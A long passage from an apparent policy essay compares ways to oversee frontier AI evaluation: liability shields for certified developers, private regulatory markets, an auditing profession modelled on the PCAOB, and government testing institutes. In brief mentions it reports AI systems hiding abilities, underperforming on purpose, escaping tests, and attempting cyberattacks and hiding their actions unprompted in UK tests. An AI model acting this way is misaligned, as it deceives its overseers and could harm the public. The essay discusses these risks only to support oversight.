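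The shield gives developers a much stronger financial reason to get certified. A developer gains from certification if the extra profit and avoided legal costs exceed the price of getting and keeping the certificate. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance each year of a $2 billion judgment over misuse, an expected cost of $20 million a year. Certification would cost it $8 million a year and bring in $3 million of extra profit. Without legal protection, it would lose $5 million a year by certifying. With a full shield, it would also avoid the $20 million expected cost, for a net gain of $15 million a year.

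But the shield also weakens the developer's reason to take care beyond what its certifier requires. Suppose the same developer could halve its risk of a judgment by spending $4 million on closer monitoring of users. Without a shield, the monitoring would be worthwhile because it would save $10 million in expected judgments. With a full shield, it would save the developer nothing. If the certifier failed to require the monitoring, the public would be less safe than under ordinary liability, and victims could sue only the person who misused the model, who may have no money. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, argues more generally in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a poorly built system of assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

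The shield does not cover some of the most serious dangers. Ball would leave a developer liable if, for example, its model escaped from a test and defrauded people, because this is not misuse by a customer. That seems right, but the shield then gives developers no extra reason to seek certification against loss of control. The incentive could also be weak for work that governments treat as a matter of national security. Leicht likes the proposal overall, but in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* he sees limits to it in several settings, including this one.

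Legislators could offer less protection. *Putting Private Governance into Action*, published in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposed a safe harbour from all tort liability in a state, but the later paper limits it to misuse and describes weaker versions. One is a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the claimant proves otherwise. If this halved the developer's chance of losing in the example above, the developer would still gain 3 + 10 − 8 = $5 million from certification and would keep some reason to take extra care. Ball warns that some companies would not join for this smaller benefit. Another version would limit the full shield to incidents below some size, such as $500 million in property damage. This would preserve liability for the largest harms, but a neutral party would have to estimate the damage before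 a lawsuit.

Fathom, which is funded by philanthropists and takes no donations from frontier developers, has changed its version of the proposal over time. In 2025, its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* proposed voluntary certification, with tort protection that states could choose to offer. Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Freedman, prefer a rebuttable presumption and also expect demand from other sources, such as cheaper insurance and government contracts that require verification. Fathom also sponsored California's SB 813, and Fathom (2026) announced that the legislature passed it on 30 August. The bill that passed probably lacked the liability shield in an earlier draft.

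By June 2026, Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* called for compulsory verification for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. For lesser harms, it would keep incentives such as legal protection. This moves Fathom closer to Hadfield and Clark's original scheme. Developers that must buy verification don't need legal protection as an incentive to do so.

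### The threat of revocation

In Ball's scheme, a shield is worth the same whichever licensed body grants it, so developers have an incentive to choose the least demanding one. Ball's answer is to penalise a negligent certifier's clients as well as the certifier. Suppose companies A and B both choose a lenient certifier, and B's model then causes major harm. If the commission finds the certifier was negligent, it can revoke the certifier's licence, and A loses its shield along with B. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier that attracts careless companies.

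This reply depends somewhat less on the government's foresight, since a major harm is usually visible. But officials must still work out whether the certifier was negligent or unlucky, and a penalty after a catastrophe comes too late. The threat may also be weak, because A loses little if it can get a new certificate from another body within weeks. Hyperdimensional discusses making developers retroactively liable for harms egregious enough that the developers lose their certification, which would be a stronger deterrent.

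A popular certifier might also be hard to punish. If it certified most frontier developers, officials might hesitate to revoke its licence because doing so would expose them all to lawsuits at once. Clark and Hadfield draw a similar lesson from credit rating agencies, where a threat to disqualify one is hard to believe because so many financial rules rely on them.

Hadfield and Clark also hope that private regulators will expose rivals who cheat. The regulators would have a commercial reason to do so, but officials would need enough expertise to tell a sound complaint from an attempt to damage a competitor. Some of Ball's other safeguards take less technical judgement to enforce. He suggests making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry. Officials can check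 compliance using financial and employment records.

### A game between regulators and developers

Bova and colleagues studied how a government could pay private regulators to do good work. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players try different strategies and tend to copy whoever is doing better. The players in their model are 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies. The government sets the payments but is not a player.

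In the model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good evaluation tools, which costs it one unit of profit. In the main example, a regulator that invests has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, and one that doesn't invest never catches any. Companies observe the regulator's choice and then decide whether to develop AI safely. A company that skips safety work is faster and more likely to reach the market first, but it risks a disaster. When a regulator catches an unsafe company, it slows the company to half the speed of a safe one. The model is most interesting where competition pushes companies to skip safety work even though society would be better off if they did the work.

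The government can't see which regulators have invested. If it paid them all a flat fee, they would take the money and save the cost of investing. Bova and colleagues therefore compare two other schemes. "Bounty incentives" pay a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. "Vigilant incentives" pay every regulator but take the money back if it misses an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, a regulator's profits are as follows:

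| How companies behave | Bounty: regulator invests | Bounty: does not invest | Vigilant: regulator invests | Vigilant: does not invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator invests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail because a good regulator deters the unsafe behaviour it is paid to catch. If companies behave safely whenever their regulator has invested in its tools, the regulator catches nobody, loses the 1 unit it invested, and would do better not to invest. Under vigilant incentives, the same regulator keeps its payment of 1.2 units and makes a profit of 0.2, while one that didn't invest misses the unsafe companies and has to return the payment. The payment only needs to exceed the cost of investing.

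The simulations mostly agreed. With bounties, regulators stopped investing and companies behaved as if there were no market. With vigilant incentives, many regulators invested and many companies became safer, but some did not. When companies were always safe, regulators could make 1.2 units by not investing, so they grew complacent and unsafe companies returned.

Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government regulator that always invests and catches unsafe companies at the same rate. Unlike the market, the government regulator eliminated unsafe behaviour wherever society would prefer safety. But it also slowed companies down where, in the model, taking the risk was better for society. The market did this much less, because private regulators stopped investing when they couldn't deter companies. Bova and colleagues favour the market on balance, since a government will rarely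 know which case it is in.

This supports a regulatory market for catastrophic risk less strongly than it first appears to. The market's main advantage was avoiding over-regulation, and the study finds that over-regulation matters much less when a disaster would do great harm to outsiders. The study also gives both systems the same detection rate, so it does not test Hadfield and Clark's central claim that private regulators would invent better methods.

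The model doesn't test the worry about lenient regulators either, because it assigns companies to regulators and doesn't let them shop around. Bova and colleagues expect that in a real market companies would pay more to regulators they think will be favourable. They also leave out collusion and capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, though they argue that a company would find it harder to capture many private regulators than one public agency. Vigilant incentives work only if the government can find the unsafe companies that a regulator missed, so they too depend on the government's ability to judge the licensees.

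### Too few clients

The model has 50 companies, far more than there are frontier developers. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three companies could not sustain a competitive market of regulators. They suggest capping each regulator's market share and making it easier for companies to switch regulators. Officials could enforce these rules without judging anyone's safety work.

However, a cap on market share could make regulators more dependent on each client. Six companies signed the White House accord. If they all paid equal fees, a regulator that served all six and had no other income would get about 17% of its revenue from each, already above the usual limits for auditors in other fields. A regulator capped at a third of the market would have only two clients and get half its revenue from each. If clients could switch regulators more easily, it would be even more afraid of losing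 one.

Hadfield and Clark also argue that a government would find it easier to oversee five or ten private regulators than a thousand AI companies. This may be true of AI in general, but at the frontier there might be as many regulators as developers.

A global market would help a little. A private regulator could hold licences from several governments, each with its own requirements, and a developer could use the same regulator in all those countries. Clark and Hadfield give the example of an international programme for medical devices, which had 14 private auditing organisations and 2,711 participating manufacturers by August 2018. Private regulators of frontier AI would have only a handful of potential clients worldwide. Ball expects some private bodies to specialise, for example in open-weight models or robotics. This would bring in more clients but would not reduce a frontier specialist's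 dependence on the largest developers.

Fathom now accepts part of this objection. It still wants a growing number of IVOs, but says a competitive marketplace suits voluntary certification better than it suits the compulsory verification Fathom proposes for catastrophic risks. It leaves open whether to use a marketplace or a single IVO.

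## The case for an auditing profession

In a licensed market, government officials have to judge how well each private regulator works. Supporters of an auditing profession would leave much of that judgement to other auditors, overseen by a public body. On this view, a developer may choose and pay its auditor, as companies do with their accountants, so long as the auditor would lose more by writing a false report than by losing a client.

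### What a profession adds to a contract

In *Professionalism*, the sociologist Eliot Freidson (2001) described three ways of organising work. Consumers control work in a free market, managers control it in a bureaucracy, and specialised workers control their own work in a profession. Real jobs mix these idealised types. A hospital surgeon, for example, answers to patients, managers and a medical board.

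According to *How the logics of the market, bureaucracy, professionalism and care are reconciled*, two beliefs support professional control: that only people with the right training and experience can do the work, and that the work cannot be reduced to a standard procedure. Both are fairly plausible for AI evaluation, since no official could list in advance every way to check whether a model is hiding an ability.

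*Same same but different*, an article on medical ethics, explains that Freidson also considered monopoly and self-government essential to a profession. Members can abuse a monopoly by keeping newcomers out and fees high, but it also gives them something to lose.

In accountancy, anyone who wants to sign the audit of a US public company must first pass exams and obtain a state licence. A code of conduct bars them from, for example, owning shares in the client. Auditors owe duties to investors and the public that override their obligations to the client. A disciplinary body can end an auditor's career, and investors who relied on a careless audit can sometimes sue. The Illinois act includes a few such rules, but its audit provisions don't make anyone responsible for admitting or expelling auditors.

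The threat of expulsion outweighs the fee only if inspectors are likely enough to notice a bad audit. Suppose an auditor would earn $3 million over five years by keeping a developer happy, and losing its accreditation would cost it $20 million in future profit. If inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering that it dropped an awkward finding, its expected loss is $2 million, less than it would earn by dropping the finding. At a 20% chance, the expected loss rises to $4 million, and it would do better to report the finding. A specialist with only two or three clients has much less future profit at stake, so the same threat would deter it less.

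### Proposed rules for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want the evaluation field to set up an accreditation programme. Auditors would qualify in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then add endorsements in areas such as biosecurity or cybersecurity. Firms could earn accreditation through their qualified staff and quality controls. People without accreditation could still do narrow technical jobs on an audit, and academics could train to work as auditors alongside their research. Both measures would help ease the shortage of evaluators, which strict entry rules might otherwise worsen. California's new registry also controls entry, but may not test competence.

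The independence rules have to suit a field in which many experts hold shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to own shares directly in a company they audit, but other team members could keep their shares if they disclosed them. People moving between a developer and its auditor would have to observe a cooling-off period. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could join an audit as a subcontractor with one specific technical task.

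A firm could abuse this exception by having a lead auditor with no conflicts of interest put their name to the subcontractor's work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the danger and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. Lead auditors who sign are answerable for the report, but they may still know less about the work than the subcontractor does.

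Auditors would also keep consulting strictly separate from auditing and disclose their financial ties, perhaps in a public register. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop for the evaluator that asks for the least access. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has published a first attempt at such terms, called AEF-1. It prohibits payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

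Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard" that would specify, for example, when auditors should see information about training. AVERI is a nonprofit that Brundage co-founded to promote frontier AI auditing. Its funders include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), both of which have a stake in how the field develops, although no donor provides most of AVERI's money.

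Brundage and colleagues do not think these rules make it safe for developers to pay their auditors, because an auditor may fear losing the next contract even when the fee doesn't depend on the result. They want progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors.

### An auditor of auditors

Their most ambitious proposal is a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and fine or expel those who seriously broke the rules. The government would approve its standards, but the nonprofit could pay more than a government agency and so compete for technical staff.

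A second auditor can check an audit by repeating it with the same access. Brundage and colleagues also suggest measuring inter-rater reliability, meaning how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If one team concluded that a model could help a novice attack a power grid and another concluded that it could not, one of them would be wrong, and this would be clear before any attack happened. Agreement would prove less, because both teams could have missed the same thing.

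Repeating audits is expensive. If an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million, which is a guess, repeating one audit in five would add about $200,000 per audit on average. The developer would also have to keep the old version of the model and let a second team see confidential information.

Liability gives auditors another reason to be careful, but too much could deter them from auditing the most dangerous systems. An auditor is usually much smaller than the developer and could face claims far larger than its fee. Developers might also sue over a critical report that hurt their share price. Brundage and colleagues would therefore give auditors legal protection if they acted in good faith and followed established best practice. They want to avoid cases where neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for a harm the audit was supposed to cover.

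Academics had earlier proposed a system of AI audits. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audits in areas such as finance, health and the environment and found that their design varied widely. It concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make the developers and users of algorithms accountable, and that effective outside scrutiny would depend on the institutions around the audits. The professional model is limited because a code of conduct for hired auditors does little for outsiders, such as an academic who suspects a problem but has not been hired or given access by any developer.

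### The accountants arrive

Accountants have begun to claim this work. In a joint report, their US and Canadian professional bodies said the profession was ideally positioned to meet demand for AI assurance, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. They also urged accountants to help write the criteria, according to NYSSCPA's *CPA Canada, AICPA Report Highlights Importance of Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2025). That would give the people selling audits a large say in what an audit requires.

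In October 2026, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) announced a joint offering with AIUC, a company with its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. The partners describe the offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

The offering combines a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1. In the examination, a licensed accountant assesses the controls over a company's information systems, such as limits on who can read customer records. The certification adds technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter, as Desai explains. The results could help a bank decide whether to let an AI agent handle customers' complaints. The public would learn much less from them about whether a developer's unreleased model could sabotage safety research, because the offering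 concerns business risk rather than catastrophe.

Desai calls the offering a promising step but is not a neutral judge. Desai's firm, Schellman, announced that it was the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1, and it sells the kind of assurance that Desai says the White House accord needs. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, work to defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. These may be good rules even though they would probably cost Schellman, which already holds accreditation for some AI work, less than they would cost a new competitor.

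Desai also observes that technical evaluators and assurance professionals know different things, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Brundage and colleagues would put both on one team, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole report.

### How accountancy lost the right to police itself

Until 2002, US accountants largely regulated themselves. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wrote the auditing standards, and accounting firms reviewed each other's work. In December 2001, the energy company Enron collapsed after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts.

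Brundage and colleagues report that Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was therefore auditing work it had helped design, and a critical audit would have put both sources of income at risk. Its internal incentives also favoured keeping clients satisfied. After Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already collapsed.

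Andersen's work for Enron is evidence against relying on professional standing to keep auditors honest. As one of the world's largest accounting firms, Andersen had a great deal to lose. But much of the loss fell on partners and staff who had nothing to do with Enron, while the people who managed the account had their own reasons to keep the client happy. Rules that bind individual auditors, such as personal signatures and bans, address this problem better than a threat to the firm's reputation.

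Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the consulting that auditors could do for their audit clients and created the PCAOB. Accountants kept their licences, exams and professional bodies but lost control over the auditing of public companies, which is now partly a bureaucracy in Freidson's terms. Accountancy's record since 2002 is therefore evidence about a profession under state supervision and offers little support for self-regulation.

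The PCAOB registers audit firms, writes standards, inspects audits and punishes violations. It inspects the largest firms every year and other firms that audit public companies at least once every three years, and the law requires it to publish a report on each inspection. Its fines in auditing cases fell by half to $17.6 million in 2025, according to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. It can also remove firms from its register. PCAOB's *All Auditor Updates* (2026) lists a 6 November warning to 97 firms that they were about to lose their registration.

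### What the inspectors find

Inspectors record a "Part I.A deficiency" when an auditor did not have enough appropriate evidence for its opinion on a company's accounts or financial controls. In 2025 they examined parts of 780 audits. The table gives the share with such a deficiency, from Jha (2026), *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*.

| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
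| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| US Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Six US global network firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms that inspectors visit every year | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms, inspected at least every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

More than two decades after Enron, inspectors still found that auditors had too little evidence in nearly a quarter of the audits inspected. That rate can't be applied to all audits, because inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, as Ho and Flook (2026) point out in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

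A company's accounts can be accurate even when the audit is deficient. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, which presents the audit industry's view, notes that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. The six largest firms conducted those 312 audits, and inspectors found about 40 of them deficient.

PCAOB inspectors judge whether an auditor gathered enough evidence, so they don't have to wait for a client to go bankrupt. This is one of the more attractive features of their method for AI. An equivalent body could find that an AI auditor had accepted a developer's word about its safeguards without testing them, even if the model never hurt anyone. This partly solves the problem that makes a simple count of catastrophes inadequate in a licensed market.

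The results depend on the inspectors, however. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) reports that the Big Four's deficiency rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 8%. These swings reflect large changes in audit quality, changes in the inspections, or both.

George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that better audits explain the latest fall. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), Kramer estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that random variation produced the Big Four's improvement. Extending earlier trends would have given a rate of 14% to 17%. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the board's budget.

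Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings. Audit firms have 30 days to challenge a draft report, and can ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. Kramer admits that this is speculation, because the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections secret.

There are innocent explanations too. Ho and Flook report that EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Many smaller US firms also improved sharply, which is hard to explain if officials were protecting only the most influential firms, but a generally more lenient inspection programme could have produced the same pattern. The PCAOB's chair says the board is still working out what caused the improvement.

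The chair also wants inspectors to use audit firms' own risk assessments to find clients and accounts that need more scrutiny, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Because the firms know their clients well, this might help inspectors examine more audits and choose them better. But a firm could steer inspectors away from its weakest work by rating it as low risk. Choosing some audits at random, as the PCAOB already does, would limit this.

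An overseer of AI auditors would face the same political pressure, and perhaps more, since governments want their own country's AI companies to succeed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments appoint and remove its board members, that its funding come from diverse sources, and that people from outside the AI and auditing industries hold a significant share of the seats. Sharing appointments among governments would make it harder for one administration to replace the whole board, but it would also make the overseer much more difficult to set up, because governments would have to agree on who may inspect audits that contain some of their companies' most valuable secrets.

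### Auditing without a settled standard

Inspectors need a standard for good audits before they can call one deficient. Accountancy has rules about what a company's accounts must show and separate rules about how an auditor should check them. Frontier AI has no settled rules of either kind. Critics can therefore object that it is too early to create a profession, because it would give official titles to people who have not yet agreed on how to do the job.

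The usual reply is that standards grow out of practice. Modern financial auditing emerged in the nineteenth century, when foreigners were investing in US railways, and its rules have changed repeatedly since. In October 2026 the AICPA opened a consultation on new criteria for SOC 2, an established standard (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

AI standards can change faster. AIUC-1 is updated every quarter to reflect new research and incidents, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation to audit against it. Accreditation can also spread quickly. Sensiba says the US accreditation body ANAB first accredited a firm to certify companies under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, in September 2024, and accredited Sensiba the following May.

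This reply is convincing about procedures. Auditors who compare their work can learn which records to request, how long testing takes and how to tell whether a model is underperforming on purpose. Brundage and colleagues would fix the goals of an audit and let the methods change, because detailed rules could go out of date within months and developers could learn to satisfy them without becoming safer. Freidson's account also suggests that if nobody can reduce the work to a procedure, a shortage of detailed rules is a reason to want trained people with good judgement. But the shortage also makes those people harder to discipline, since an auditor who missed something can say that no rule required them to look for it.

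Auditing experience is less useful for deciding how much risk is acceptable, which Hadfield and Clark would leave to the government. Auditors could review a hundred models without learning whether a 1% chance of a catastrophe is too high. Financial auditors don't face this problem in the same form, because they can find that a company's accounts are accurate without deciding whether the company is a good investment.

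Audit practice also depends on who pays. The first AI audits will cover whatever developers agree to in their contracts, and a standard based on those audits could turn the developers' preferences into professional rules. An auditor who asked for more access than usual would then look unreasonable, even if the usual access was too limited to find a problem.

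## The case for testing by government

A licensed market and an auditing profession both need a government that can tell good evaluations from bad ones. Supporters of public provision want officials who can do this to test the models themselves. The UK and the US each set up a small institute for this purpose in 2023. The institutes don't charge developers a fee and can't force them to take part.

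### What a government can offer

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. A published finding that a model can help a novice make a pathogen fits this description. Suppose the test costs $2 million and the result is worth $200,000 to each of 30 insurers, hospitals and foreign governments. Together they value it at $6 million, but none would pay for the test alone, and each would prefer that somebody else paid. The developer might pay, but it would then choose what to test.

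Governments already supply this sort of information about cars. The US road-safety agency crashes cars into walls with dummies inside and publishes the data. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares this with testing AI. The think tank IFP argues that only a government team will answer some questions about AI, such as whether a foreign model contains a backdoor. American developers have little reason to pay to find that out.

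A public tester also keeps its income after an unwelcome report, whereas a hired evaluator may lose its next contract.

Governments also know things that private evaluators don't. To judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a tester needs to know how people build such weapons, and much of this is secret. A tester without a security clearance might not notice that the model had supplied a crucial missing step. US testing agreements allow work in classified settings, and experts from several agencies take part, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can measure what a model can do even if the public version would refuse.

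Finally, a state can make access compulsory by requiring developers to hand over each model before release and fining those that refuse. But it could also give private evaluators a legal right to access, as Illinois has partly done for auditors, so this argument supports an access law as much as it supports testing by public employees.

### The British and American institutes

The UK institute is now called the AI Security Institute. The US institute began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department.

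| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Under a third of the UK institute's total staff in July 2026 |
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million, or about $15 million with a temporary loan |
| Legal basis | No regulatory powers | No law sets out its duties |
| Testing | 16 models in its first year | Over 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Publication | Research, tools and some test findings | Paused reports on its model reviews in June 2026, but later published one on a Chinese model |
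| Can a developer refuse? | Yes | Yes |

Estimates of the funding gap differ because only some count the loan. ABC News puts the UK institute's budget at about eight times that of its US counterpart, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts the loan and puts it at almost six times. The UK's AI Security Institute says it also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

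The UK's AI Security Institute tests models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta before wide release. In its recent tests, AI systems attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hid their actions without being instructed to, according to Eastern Eye. The institute also publishes research that no single developer would have much reason to buy. In October 2026, it reported that filtering dangerous material out of a biological model's training data worked as a safeguard, but that further training could undo the effect.

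There is some evidence that the UK institute finds more vulnerabilities than its American counterpart. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US one. But developers decide what goes into these documents, and some American findings may be classified.

CAISSI leads the US government's unclassified tests and focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It must also assess foreign models and the state of international competition, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

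### The May agreements and the June order

On 5 May 2026, the US centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, which it had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The agreements cover tests before and after release as well as joint research.

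The administration had mostly left AI developers alone until then. According to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release*, the immediate cause of the change was Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company had declined to release it publicly.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the leading role to other agencies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directed officials to develop a classified benchmark for models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

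Under a voluntary framework, a developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The executive order states that this does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit. A draft in May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

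Officials finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August and briefed companies on it three days later, but did not publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only companies that might take part would see the details. Semafor noted that a developer outside the briefing could struggle to decide whether to join the scheme without having read the framework. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished.

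### Money, pay and speed

The first objection to public testing is that governments can't afford the necessary staff. Ordinary US federal pay in Washington was capped at $195,200 in 2025, and frontier developers pay senior researchers far more. IFP says the US centre would need to use special hiring powers to exceed that limit for its team leaders.

The UK institute's size suggests that a government can recruit good people if it budgets for them. Even the US centre employs Paul Christiano, who previously led work on aligning models at OpenAI. Instability may be a bigger obstacle than salary. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST now also runs the centre.

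IFP estimates that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, and that a version able to do everything the administration has asked of it would cost $84 million. IFP wants a larger centre, and based its estimates partly on conversations with evaluation organisations. But even the lower estimate is well above current funding. The president has requested $27 million for 2027, although IFP notes that officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos.

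Governments can also buy expertise. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemical risks developed through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Contracting brings back some of the problems that public provision is meant to avoid. For example, Meta, whose models the government might want to test, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

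Critics also expect governments to be slow. The US centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, gives some idea of its pace. The model came out on 16 June. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days later, and NIST released it nine days after that. The assessment itself would have fitted into the 30 days that the June order allows. However, it found GLM-5.2 about as capable as a model OpenAI had released the previous December, so the testers mostly had to look for abilities they had seen before. A model with new abilities would probably take longer.

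More computing power can make up for some of the lost time. The UK institute warned in July that low-budget tests can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A government that allows a month for testing and funds little computing could therefore pass a dangerous model even if no one makes a mistake. A private evaluator with the same time and money would face the same problem.

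### Political direction

Public testers depend on politicians instead of clients, and the events of 2026 show how much this can matter.

In June, the Commerce Department put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market until the company strengthened their security. The US centre seems to have tested at least one of the models days earlier. Transformer reports that the test results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic to the treasury secretary, who does not directly oversee AI testing.

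A government can act against a developer even without a testing law, so refusing a voluntary test might hurt the developer. But if officials can restrict a model without relying on the tests, a developer gains less from passing them and may do better to build good relations with the White House.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that, by November, staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff will soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others think the centre will gain influence, and perhaps money, by being closer to the president.

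The government's other interests make this worse. CAISSI's mandate includes ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI standards" ("SI" is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence) and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A critical finding about an American model could help a foreign regulator argue for such regulation.

Governments also buy AI, which could bias their testing of it. Earlier in 2026, the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. An Anthropic executive might reasonably doubt that officials would judge the company's next model purely on the evidence. Officials might also judge a developer's model too favorably if the Pentagon relied on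 that developer.

Moving the centre out of the Department of Commerce would not obviously help. Some members of Congress have considered putting it in the Department of Energy, the Department of War or the State Department, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth. But the Department of War was a customer of Anthropic and fell out with it, and the Department of Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

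A better reply is to put the centre's duties in law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would do this and raise the centre's funding to $20 million. A statute would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre or ignore its purpose, but protecting individual findings would require more specific rules, such as a fixed term for the director and a duty to publish.

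If the UK and US institutes both test a model, American officials will find it harder to hide a serious problem. The UK has less to lose than the US from criticizing most American developers, though Google DeepMind is headquartered in London and the British government wants AI investment too.

### Secrecy

Secrecy weakens the claim that government testing produces a public good. In June, administration officials told the US centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the executive order. Insurers, hospitals and academics can't use results they never see. The government can still use them, for instance to repair its own computer systems, so secret testing has some public value.

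The pause was not complete, as the GLM-5.2 assessment appeared in July. According to NIST (2026), it included results on how well the model resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards. Readers could therefore learn about weaknesses in a Chinese model while the centre's reviews of American models stayed private. This may partly be because GLM-5.2 was already public and no developer had shared it in confidence. But a government that promotes its own AI industry would also be tempted to publish the weaknesses of foreign models and keep those of domestic models private.

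Some secrecy is sensible. A detailed account of how a model breaks into computers would help criminals, and a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to answer them. But these reasons don't justify hiding the whole framework. Officials could publish who decides, how long testing lasts, which dangers it covers and whether each developer took part, while keeping the test questions secret.

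The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These private nonprofits already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Their government contracts restrict outside work, so they take no money from developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

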